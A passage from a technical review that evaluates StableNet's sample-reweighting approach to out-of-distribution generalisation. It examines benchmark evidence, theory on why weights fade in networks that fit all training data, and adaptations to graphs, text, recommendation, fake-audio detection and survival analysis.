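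Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The unbalanced PACS tests used between 331 and 784 images of each style, so the choice of test images alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.9 points. StableNet's lead of 3.6 points over RSC is probably real. When the largest domain was only three times the size of the others, the lead was 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

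The competing methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues ran JiGen, DG-MMLD and RSC with their originally published settings, which nobody had tuned for unbalanced data. They copied the other methods' results from the methods' original papers for classic PACS, the only test in the table where StableNet did not come first.

Ordinary training's lower accuracy in the unbalanced setting is due to less training data as well as unequal domains. With sketches as the test domain, the unbalanced training set has 2,858 images, while the three remaining styles contain 6,062 in total.

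### Where the gains agree with the theory

If StableNet works by weakening spurious correlations, it should help more when those correlations are stronger. The MNIST-M results show this pattern:

| Share of each digit's images on its main background | Ordinary training | DG-MMLD | StableNet | StableNet's gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 96.93 | 96.89 | 97.35 | 0.4 |
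| 50% | 93.76 | 94.61 | 95.33 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 88.13 | 89.72 | 91.24 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 81.48 | 88.44 | 87.04 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 68.43 | 69.13 | 75.69 | 7.3 |
| 95% | 66.11 | 71.39 | 75.46 | 9.4 |

However, StableNet cannot have made digit and background independent here. Zhang and colleagues divided the 200 backgrounds into ten subsets, one for each digit, so each background appears with only one digit in training, however the samples are weighted.

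The weights could still help by giving more influence to images with rarer backgrounds, so that recognising one background is less useful. Backgrounds in different subsets may also share colours and textures, which the weights could balance. The experiments do not test either explanation.

The gains on PACS are harder to explain. *OoD-Bench* (2021) measures two kinds of shift. Diversity shift comes from features that appear only in training or only in testing, and correlation shift comes from changes in how shared features are related to the label. PACS scores 0.81 for diversity and 0.00 for correlation, compared with 0.11 and 0.24 for NICO. The main difficulty in PACS is therefore that the test images have an unfamiliar style, and reweighting cartoons and photos does not add sketches to the training data.

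In the unbalanced setting, every style contains the categories in the same proportions, so style doesn't predict the category. StableNet's gain of 6.7 points on unbalanced PACS must therefore come from something other than breaking a link between style and category. Zhang and colleagues credit the removal of subtler correlations between relevant and irrelevant features. But changing the sample weights at every step may also keep the network from overfitting the training images, which would help on new styles whether or not the features became more independent.

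The flexible PACS test links style to category, but its training data lack the combinations of the two that reweighting would need. All the training sketches show elephants, guitars, horses or houses, while all the test sketches show dogs, giraffes or people. When the largest domain was three times the size of the others, StableNet classified 38.2% of the test sketches correctly, compared with 28.5% for ordinary training. DG-MMLD reached 37.7% without decorrelating features, so most of this gain did not require decorrelation.

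### Ablations and saliency maps

Zhang and colleagues ran ablations on NICO, removing or changing parts of StableNet to see how much each contributed, and presented the results as graphs. StableNet did better with random Fourier features than when it removed only linear correlations. They conclude that nonlinear dependence is common in visual features, and that using more Fourier features makes the representation more independent but takes more computation.

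They also tested different sizes for the store that summarises earlier batches. Without a store, accuracy varied noticeably. A larger store made the results much steadier but raised accuracy only slightly. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that the stored averages preserve little of the dependence between features. The store may help mainly by stopping each batch's weights from depending entirely on a few images.

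The ablations do not include a version with random weights that are as uneven as the learned ones. Such a test would show whether the gain comes from decorrelation or just from varying the weights during training. It would be especially useful for PACS, where the theory doesn't explain the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also compared saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's score for a category. They computed how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, then smoothed the result. The maps highlight both the object and its surroundings with ordinary training, but mostly the object with StableNet.

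The saliency maps reflect how a network was trained. JiGen's, for example, have bright lines along the edges of its jigsaw pieces. But the StableNet paper shows only selected examples and does not measure how much of the saliency falls on the object across a whole test set. The maps also show the effect of very small changes to an image, whereas in practice we want to know what happens when the whole background changes. Placing the same animals on new backgrounds and comparing the predictions would test this more directly.

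### NICO++

The most informative later test comes from the same research group. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) introduced a dataset of 232,400 photographs in 80 categories. Each category is photographed in ten contexts shared by all categories, such as grass, water and dim light, and in ten contexts of its own. They compared StableNet with 15 other methods, including ordinary training, using the same network and training schedule for all of them.

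In the main test, the networks learned from six of the shared contexts and classified photographs from the other four. The table gives the average accuracy for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network than ResNet-18. The two splits use different test contexts.

| Method | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.62 | 79.08 |
| StableNet | 78.84 | 80.15 |
| CORAL | 79.24 | 80.56 |
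| SWAD | 79.50 | 80.00 |
| EoA | 79.45 | 80.67 |
| Ordinary training on the test contexts | 85.53 | 86.29 |

StableNet came fifth in the first split and third in the second. It doesn't need context labels, unlike CORAL, which makes the covariances of the features similar across contexts. But SWAD and EoA don't need the labels either. Both average a network's parameters over the course of training, and EoA also combines several networks, but neither is designed to make features independent.

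StableNet's gain over ordinary training was small but consistent. Zhang, He and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and on NICO++ the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 0.05 points for StableNet and 0.10 for ordinary training. The gain of about one point is much larger than this variation. StableNet's accuracy also had a lower standard deviation between test contexts in five of seven comparisons, which covered three choices of test contexts and three starting networks.

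The runs varied more on PACS, where the standard deviation between seeds was 1.25 points for StableNet and 0.81 for RSC. The half-point difference between them in the 2021 classic test is therefore not meaningful.

Two further tests on NICO++ come closer to isolating the effect of spurious correlations. In both, two contexts dominate the training images of each category. In the "random" test, a context that goes with one category in training can go with another at test time. In the "compositional" test, the dominant contexts never appear in the test images, which is meant to rule out misleading correlations between those contexts and the labels. This table shows StableNet's gain over ordinary training, in percentage points:

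| Network | Main test, two splits | Random | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 2.5 and 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 1.2 and 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, random starting parameters | 2.3 and 1.1 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

For all three networks, StableNet helped more when contexts could be misleading. With the pretrained ResNet-50, it was also the most accurate method in the random test, at 77.37%, ahead of EoA at 76.22%. These results are better evidence for the theory than the PACS results because StableNet's advantage with ResNet-50 nearly disappears when the dominant contexts cannot be misleading. But the two tests also differ in other ways, including which contexts appear in training.

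Even the largest of these gains is much smaller than the 8-point gain on the original NICO. The decline is not specific to StableNet. RSC's advantage over ordinary training fell from 5.9 points on NICO to 0.6 and 0.4 in the two main splits of NICO++. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also found a gain of 0.6 points for RSC on NICO++ with a pretrained ResNet-50. Pretraining cannot fully explain the decline, because StableNet's gains were also small for the ResNet-50 with random starting parameters. The larger and more varied training set probably matters as well.

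### Tuned baselines

A shared training schedule makes a comparison fairer, but it may suit some methods better than others. DomainBed, a set of benchmarks by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, also standardises the search for each method's settings. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows the DomainBed protocol with a pretrained ResNet-50, holding out part of the training domains to choose the best model and repeating the runs on several data splits.

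Ordinary training is often hard to beat in such comparisons. In *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024), ordinary training averaged 86.2% on PACS over three runs, while ten other methods ranged from 84.0% to 86.7%. The standard deviations between runs were 0.2 to 1.9 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for invariant risk minimization, and 86.4% for SAGM, the strongest of the existing methods it lists for PACS.

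StableNet appears to have no published accuracy under the DomainBed protocol, so it is unclear how much of its 4.8-point gain on classic PACS would remain under it. Using test images to select the model would narrow the gap between StableNet and ordinary training, since Zhang, He and colleagues found that it improved ordinary training on PACS by 2.7 points and StableNet by only 1.0.

Some later papers report StableNet's results without running it again. *Domain Decorrelation with Potential Energy Ranking* (2022) gives 62.62% for its own method on NICO and 59.76% for StableNet. Its figures for StableNet and the other existing methods are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so the table does not confirm StableNet's result. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* uses similar sample weights as one part of a method for removing data from a trained model, which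 is a different task.

StableNet is also missing from a large benchmark of subpopulation shift, a change in how common different groups are. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They found that existing methods help with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others.

The Waterbirds dataset would suit StableNet well because its training set contains all four combinations of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The rarest combination has only 56 of the 4,795 images, so a test would also show how well StableNet works with very uneven weights.

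### Large pretrained models

The choice of starting network can change accuracy by far more than the gains reported for StableNet. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), accuracy on PACS was 36.3% for a ResNet-50 trained from random parameters and 94.3% for a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. StableNet's best result on PACS was 84.69%, with a ResNet-18.

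Robust methods are still needed with pretrained networks. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) tested features from four such networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the person's recorded sex is the spurious feature. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group, such as water birds on land, was between 20% and 84%, depending on the features and the data. The robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%.

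No published test appears to combine StableNet with large pretrained models like these. Such a test could be simpler than the original experiments if it retrained only the final layer, as the 2026 paper does in its main comparison. The features would then stay fixed, as the theory of weighted regression assumes, and an analyst could learn one set of weights for the whole training set, as DWR and SRDO do, without StableNet's batches and stored averages. The number of features would still be a problem, because the CLIP model in that paper produces 512, as many as ResNet-18, and Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images to reweight.

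## Sample weights in networks that fit every training example

Reweighting corrects a regression that is too simple for its data. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A deep network, however, may be able to fit every training example. ResNet-18, which StableNet used in most of its tests, has about 11 million parameters, while one of the unbalanced PACS training sets had 2,858 images. If a network fits every example perfectly, its squared loss is zero under any positive weights, so the weighted loss gives no basis for choosing between perfect fits.

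### Where gradient descent ends

A large model can fit its training data perfectly with many different parameter settings. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a linear model with squared loss, the sample weights do not affect which of these settings gradient descent reaches. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training.) Each step changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, so the coefficients can move only within the space that these vectors span. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every label, so the weights change only the path gradient descent takes to it.

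The 100 photographs from the introduction show how fitting every training example can make independence weights ineffective. Suppose a linear final layer receives a background signal of +1 for water and −1 for land, and a much weaker animal signal of +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. It also receives a separate signal for each training photograph, equal to 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others, which lets it memorise labels. The layer's coefficients start at zero, and it learns to output +1 for dogs and −1 for cats with a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows how much the background and the animal contribute to the score of a new photograph.

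| Training steps | Background, equal weights | Background, independence weights | Animal, independence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The independence weights make a large difference after 10 training steps and none after 1,000. By then the layer classifies every training photograph correctly, because it has memorised the dogs on land and the cats in water. It still misclassifies a new dog on land as a cat, because the background affects its output more than the animal does. Without the signals that let it memorise photographs, the layer could only fit every training example by using the animal alone.

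### The maximum-margin boundary

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss or cross-entropy, its version for several classes. For a label of +1 or −1, let $m$ be the label times the model's score, so that $m$ is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which never reaches zero. If a linear classifier gets every example right, multiplying its coefficients by a larger number always lowers the loss, so the coefficients keep growing. For large $m$, the loss is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, and a weight changes it to

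$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from $m$. As the coefficients grow, so does $m$, so this fixed difference matters less and the boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that a whole-number weight, such as 3, is the same as having three copies of an example, and copies do not change which boundary has the largest margin.

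Convergence can be extremely slow. For example, a model with score $\theta x+b$ and loss $e^{-m}$ might be trained on a positive example at $x=1$ with a weight of 100 and a negative one at $x=-1$ with a weight of 1. Gradient descent soon brings $b$ to $\tfrac12\ln 100=2.3$, while $\theta$ keeps growing. The boundary is at $-2.3/\theta$, so it eventually approaches the midpoint, 0. Doubling $\theta$ from 10 to 20 moves the boundary from −0.23 to −0.115, but $\theta$ grows only with the logarithm of training time, so this doubling multiplies the training time by about 22,000.

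In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that a linear classifier on separable data reaches the same limit for any weights between $1/M$ and $M$. Their bound on the difference remaining after $t$ steps shrinks as $1/\log t$. For a class of neural networks trained with a vanishingly small penalty, they prove that the margin approaches the same maximum regardless of the weights. This result is weaker than the one for linear classifiers because two networks with the same margin can still classify new images differently.

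### Fading weights in experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed that the effect of weights fades in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which even out random differences.

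The effect of the weights often lasted longer than a normal training run. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Flipping 5% of the labels in the cat-and-dog data did not restore the effect of the weights, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. Removing some examples of one class had a lasting effect, and giving the rest of that class more weight did not undo it.

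*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a course project, found a similar early effect on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues ran a test more relevant to stable learning, using 3,255 CelebA photographs in which hair colour was correlated with recorded sex. The smallest of the four groups had 33 photographs. With cross-entropy loss, group weights had little effect once a ResNet-50 fitted all the training images. These experiments all weighted examples by class or group, so they are only indirect evidence about decorrelating weights.

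### Weights that change during training

StableNet computes new weights at every step, so results for fixed weights do not directly apply to it. Zhai and colleagues study generalized reweighting, which covers any method that trains on a weighted loss, even if the weights change during training. This includes most forms of distributionally robust optimization. For linear models with squared loss, training ends at the same model however the weights change, provided the training error goes to zero. They prove that the error does go to zero if the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small.

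They extend the result to very wide neural networks with squared loss. For a network of width $d$, the final predictions with and without weights differ by at most the order of $d^{-1/4}$, a bound that halves when the network becomes 16 times as wide. The proof relies on the network's internal features barely changing during training. StableNet is meant to change those features, so the theorem does not rule out a lasting effect of its weights on them.

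### Early stopping and strong penalties

One reply to the objection is to stop training while the weights still have an effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones not until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

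Their theory treats each example's features as free parameters. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the slowest distinction takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn as the fastest, or 3.2 times for $R=10$. Weighting examples by the inverse square root of their class's frequency reduces this ratio to 1.13 for $R=10$, and to at most 1.41 for any $R$, without changing the solution that training reaches.

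Xu, Ye and Ruan also analyse training that stops after finitely many steps. Their bound on a network's test error adds two main terms. One is the share of training examples whose margin is below a chosen $\gamma$, with each example weighted by its density ratio $\eta$. The other is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]}{n}},$$

where the square root again reflects the effective sample size. Good weights can lower the bound by producing a larger margin sooner. By this standard, weights should emphasise examples near the boundary, which is not what decorrelation aims for.

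A strong penalty on the squared coefficients can also keep the weights relevant. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of their effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The photograph example shows why. Suppose the loss is the weighted sum of squared errors plus $\mu$ times the sum of squared coefficients. After allowing for the memorising signals, a photograph with weight $w$ influences the other coefficients as if its weight were

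$$\frac{w\mu}{w+\mu}.$$

With a tiny $\mu$, this is close to $\mu$ for every photograph, so the weights have no effect. The independence weights give unusual photographs four times the weight of usual ones, but the effective ratio is 1.1 at $\mu=0.1$ and 3.4 at $\mu=10$. At $\mu=10$, the weights reduce the background's contribution from 0.53 to 0.07. But the penalty also leaves the animal's contribution at 0.02, so the layer still misclassifies a new dog on land.

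Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty makes a difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If a wide network's training error ends below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the sample weights matter, and that nobody has a principled way to choose it. The choice is even harder in stable learning, because relying on spurious features improves accuracy on held-out training data.

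### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to the exponential tail of the usual losses. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly once $m$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$:

$$\frac{1}{\big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{\alpha}}.$$

Doubling a large $m$ divides this loss by about $2^\alpha$ for every example, so the weights keep their relative influence as the coefficients grow. In the two-point example with $\alpha=1$, the boundary settles at −0.65 instead of drifting back to 0.

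In that example, the positive point's $m$ ends up $100^{1/3}$ times as large as the negative point's. The same cube root appears in Wang and colleagues' theory for classes of unequal size. If one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, they recommend a weight of about $\tau^3$ for the rare class, where standard importance weighting would use $\tau$. In their high-dimensional setting, the weighted classifier's error can then go to zero as the data and dimension grow, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8.

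The polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points in tests on CelebA and an unbalanced set of CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, using networks that fitted every training example. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and the polynomial loss remained better on CIFAR-10.

StableNet uses cross-entropy, so testing it with a different loss would be simple. It is unclear which power of the weights would work best, because cubing independence weights makes the features dependent again.

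### Learning weights by testing the trained model

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, choose weights by their effect on the trained network. Two of the researchers, Renzhe Xu and Peng Cui, also worked on StableNet. The method, MAPLE, repeats two steps:

1. Train a network from scratch on the weighted examples.
2. Measure how well it generalises on a validation set, and adjust the weights to improve that measure.

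This requires information that StableNet does not use. In tests with coloured digits and similar data, MAPLE used environment labels to measure whether the network relied on unstable features. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it used the average loss on the worst-predicted fifth of a validation set. That set had group labels such as "water bird on land", although the training examples had none.

MAPLE's accuracy in the worst group was 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. Weighting the training groups by their known sizes gave 87.4% and 83.3%. Weights learned with a ResNet-18 worked equally well for training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

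These results do not show that weights still matter once a network fits all its data, because Zhou and colleagues stopped each round of training after three epochs on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, and they penalised large coefficients. MAPLE also gives some examples a weight of zero, which removes them from training. The maximum-margin argument applies only when all weights are positive, because removing an example can move the boundary. Selecting a balanced subset, as some stable-learning methods do, can therefore have a lasting effect where positive weights would not.

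Zhou and colleagues argue that MAPLE resists overfitting because it searches over sample weights, which are far fewer than the network's parameters. Their bound on the generalisation error depends on the number of possible weightings, not the network's size. But if each training example has just two possible weights and the validation set is 10% of the data, the bound is about 3.5 times the full range of the loss, so it guarantees nothing.

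### What could still make StableNet work

The regression theory does not explain how decorrelating weights could help a network that fits every training example, but StableNet's measured gains have several possible explanations. Training may end before the effect of the weights fades. The weights may also improve the network's features early in training, and those features may persist after the weights stop having an effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals and is standard in ResNet-18, may also prolong the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that a similar network with batch normalisation still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, while the same network without it did not.

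The ablations by Zhang and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations. A more direct test would compare applying the weights only in the first few epochs with applying them only after the network fits its training images. If the early weights produced most of the gain, that would support the explanation based on features.

Retraining only the final layer of a finished network avoids much of the problem, because this layer often has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work in this case but need to be larger than usual. For two normally distributed classes and squared loss, let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that equalises the two classes' errors is

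$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta},\qquad \delta<2\pi.$$

With $\pi=0.2$ and $\delta=0.2$, the weight is 7, whereas the usual ratio of class sizes gives 4. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight equalises the errors.

With 512 features and Waterbirds' 4,795 training images, $\delta$ is about 0.11, so the rare class would have to make up more than 5% of the data, but the rarest combination of bird and background makes up 1.2%. The formula covers classes, not combinations of features, but it suggests that decorrelating weights could fail for such rare combinations even when the final layer cannot memorise its training data.

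## Uses with graphs, text, audio, survival data and learning agents

StableNet requires a list of features that mean the same thing in every example, and a loss that is a sum over examples. Photographs passed through a network meet both conditions. Other kinds of data may not, so researchers who adapted the method to them had to decide what counts as a feature and where to apply the weights in the loss.

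### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Graph neural networks compute features for each node from its neighbours, then combine them into a representation of the whole graph. *OOD-GNN* (2021) adapts StableNet's approach from images to graphs, learning weights for the training graphs that decorrelate all the coordinates of this representation. On D&D200, where the test proteins are larger than the training ones, its accuracy was 60.3%, against 54.3% for the best competing method. On MOLHIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating, it scored 79.5 against 79.1.

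In *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-Of-Distribution Graphs*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue against decorrelating every coordinate of a graph's representation. The nitrogen and oxygen atoms of an NO2 group may affect different coordinates, but they belong together in every molecule, so decorrelating those coordinates gains nothing. Their method, StableGNN, first sorts each graph's nodes into seven or eight clusters, which are meant to correspond to subgraphs such as an NO2 group or a carbon ring. It then learns weights that reduce the dependence between clusters but not within them. The network uses no weights for the first part of training, which avoids balancing features that are still arbitrary.

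StableGNN was tested on artificial graphs in which a house-shaped subgraph determines the label and a star-shaped one often accompanies it. Of the graphs with a house, 90% in the training set and 25% in the test set were also given a star. A standard graph network classified 69.7% of the test graphs correctly, and StableGNN classified 76.4%. The final model was chosen using validation graphs in which only 50% of those with a house had a star. An analyst with one biased dataset would not have such validation graphs.

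StableGNN also beat its base networks on eight sets of real molecules. It adds both clustering and weights to those networks, and the paper's comparisons separate their effects. Averaged over the six classification datasets, the base network GraphSAGE scored 76.3, clustering raised this to 76.5, and adding weights that decorrelated the clusters raised it to 78.2. Weights that decorrelated every coordinate of the clustered representation gave 76.4, no better than clustering alone. This supports decorrelating subgraphs rather than individual coordinates. The results on the two regression datasets are less favourable. On one of them, Mollipo, clustering alone cut the error from 0.791 to 0.697, and the weights did not reduce it further.

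According to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning*, later researchers criticised both methods for removing so many dependencies that the effective sample becomes too small. *Learning to Reweight for Graph Neural Network* (2023) addresses this problem with L2R-GNN, which, like DVD, decorrelates variables only if they are in different groups.

StableGNN's formula for weighted dependence has a flaw similar to StableNet's. It multiplies each cluster's features by the graph's weight and then measures the dependence between the results. If two clusters' features equaled 1 in every graph, they would be independent, but after multiplication both would equal the graph's weight and appear perfectly dependent. The correct calculation leaves the features unchanged and multiplies the contribution of each pair of graphs by the product of their weights.

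### Text

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a standard training set, sentence pairs that share many words are usually labelled as entailment, so models learn to rely on the overlap. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this gives the wrong answer, such as "The banker thanked the singer" and "The singer thanked the banker", which use the same words although the first does not imply the second.

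*Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) decorrelates the coordinates of BERT's sentence representation. It uses StableNet's random Fourier features and weighted covariance formula, including the error in that formula. The method, DePro, adds a second step called purification, which finds the words that most affect the loss and trains the network to keep information about them in the sentence representation.

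| Version | MNLI | HANS | FEVER Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.3 | 61.1 | 55.2 |
| Purification only | 84.7 | 63.2 | 57.5 |
| Decorrelation only | 82.6 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Both (DePro) | 83.2 | 70.3 | 65.2 |

The last column is for a fact-checking task whose test set removes misleading clues in the wording of the claims. On both tests, most of the improvement comes from decorrelation. Decorrelation also lowers the score on ordinary MNLI data by 1.7 points, a trade-off the theory predicts.

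Fine-tuning may also suit the method, because Byrd and Lipton's experiment showed that sample weights lose their influence on BERT only long after fine-tuning normally ends.

### Recommendation

Some recommender systems describe each user by several vectors, one for each interest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning*, point out that such a system creates its own selection bias. If it shows someone items about dogs and cats together, the clicks it collects will link the two interests, and the next model will learn from those clicks. Their method, DESMIL, learns weights for the training examples to reduce the dependence between a user's interest vectors, measured with the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion. Each weight multiplies that example's loss for predicting the next item.

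Liu and colleagues considered a more direct method, adding the dependence between interest vectors to the loss as a penalty. But when they trained ComiRec, an existing multi-interest model, on book data, dependence and accuracy rose together early on, so a penalty could have slowed useful learning. After about 20,000 steps, dependence kept rising slowly while validation accuracy levelled off and began to fall. They take this as a sign that dependence does harm, although ordinary overfitting could produce the same curves. They report that DESMIL clearly outperformed leading recommenders on public data, on a large industrial dataset and on data split to simulate covariate shift. DESMIL has the same flaw as StableGNN because it also multiplies the vectors by the weights before measuring dependence.

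### Faked speech

Detectors of synthetic speech must handle new ways of faking a voice and distortion from telephones and audio compression. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Fake Audio Detection via Deep Stable Learning*, added StableNet's weighting procedure to four existing detectors without changing their settings. They trained the detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 data and also tested them on two 2021 sets, one sent through real telephone systems and one processed by audio compressors. The table gives the equal error rate in percent, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags.

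| Detector | Telephone, without weights | Telephone, with weights | Compressed, without weights | Compressed, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 9.96 | 9.40 | 20.45 | 19.09 |
| AASIST-L | 11.44 | 8.02 | 22.40 | 19.67 |
| RawNet2 | 11.04 | 8.69 | 22.13 | 21.14 |
| TSSD | 17.75 | 15.83 | 32.10 | 29.55 |

The weights lowered the error in every case, but the largest gain is probably overstated. AASIST-L passes five groups of features to its classifier, and Wang and colleagues tried decorrelating four selections of them. The 8.02% comes from decorrelating the two groups that describe the sound's frequencies, which was the selection that did best on the test sets. Decorrelating all five groups gave 9.02%, and leaving out one of the five gave 11.68%, slightly worse than using no weights.

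It is also unclear whether decorrelation explains the gains. A telephone line adds distortion that was absent in training. This is more like the unfamiliar drawing styles in PACS than a correlation that no longer holds. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that does not aim to decorrelate features, gave AASIST-L an error of 19.58% on the compressed recordings, about the same as reweighting did.

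### Survival times

Survival analysis predicts how long it takes until an event such as death or relapse. For many patients the event has not happened by the time the study ends or they leave it, so the data show only that they lasted at least that long. Statisticians call these records censored. The standard model is Cox regression, which assumes that a patient with features $x$ has the event at the rate

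$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,e^{x\cdot\beta},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate common to all patients. Stable Cox regression, a 2024 method tested across separate patient cohorts, brings decorrelating weights to this model.

A linear Cox model is as vulnerable to spurious correlations as a linear regression. Suppose that in the three-valued example, patients with a nonzero $S$ die at three times the rate of the others. The model has no $S^2$ term, so it uses $V$ as a proxy. Over a short follow-up, patients with $V=+1$ die at 2.3 times the rate of those with $V=-1$, and the model attributes this difference to $V$. At a hospital where $V$ matches only 10% of the time, the true ratio is 0.43. Independence weights bring the estimated ratio to 1.

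#### Where the weights go

Cox regression does not have a separate loss for each patient. Each time a patient dies, the loss compares that patient with everyone still under observation, called the risk set. With $t_i$ for the time at which patient $i$ dies or leaves the study, the weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{i\,\text{died}}w_i\Big[x_i\cdot\beta-\log\sum_{j:\,t_j\ge t_i}w_j\,e^{x_j\cdot\beta}\Big].$$

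The weights appear twice, once for the patient who died and once for each member of the risk set. Leaving out the risk-set weights can create a spurious effect. Suppose 100 patients have two yes-or-no features, $S$ and $V$, with 40 patients having both, 40 having neither and 10 having each one alone. $S$ triples the death rate and $V$ has no effect on it. An unweighted Cox model would get this right, given enough data. If only the deaths carry independence weights, patients with $V$ make up half of the weighted deaths, but the true rate ratios imply 65% because $V$ and $S$ are still correlated in the unweighted risk set. Over a short follow-up, the fitted model compensates by giving $V$ a rate ratio of 0.43, which makes it look protective, and raising that of $S$ from 3 to 4.9. Using the weights in both places gives the correct ratios of 1 for $V$ and 3 for $S$.

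*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) chooses sample weights according to the loss. Because the weights also appear inside the logarithm in the loss, standard methods for choosing them do not apply directly, so the paper uses a special gradient-based procedure. Learning the weights from the features alone, as in SRDO, avoids this problem because the weights are fixed before the Cox regression begins.

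#### Weights set at the start of follow-up

The risk set shrinks over time, so weights that balance the patients at the start may not balance those who remain. This usually does no harm for an unstable feature $V$. Suppose the weights make $V$ independent of the stable features $S$ at the start, survival depends only on $S$, and patients leave the study for reasons unrelated to their features. Then $V$ stays independent of $S$ among the patients still at risk. Those who die at any moment have the same average $V$ as those at risk, so the coefficient of $V$ is zero however $S$ affects survival.

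Selective dropout can invalidate this result. If patients with both a high-risk tumour and a high income tend to move to another clinic, income and tumour type become correlated among those who stay. Weights computed at the start do not remove that correlation, and a misspecified Cox model can then give income a spurious coefficient.

#### Differences between cohorts

Testing a model on separate cohorts is demanding because the cohorts may differ in much more than the correlations between features. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares six cohorts of patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. Among the cohorts treated by surgery alone, average five-year survival without recurrence ranged from 22% to 62%. Models trained on one cohort had a calibration error (roughly the average gap between predicted and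 observed risk) below 0.10 in the most similar cohorts and about 0.30 or more in dissimilar ones.

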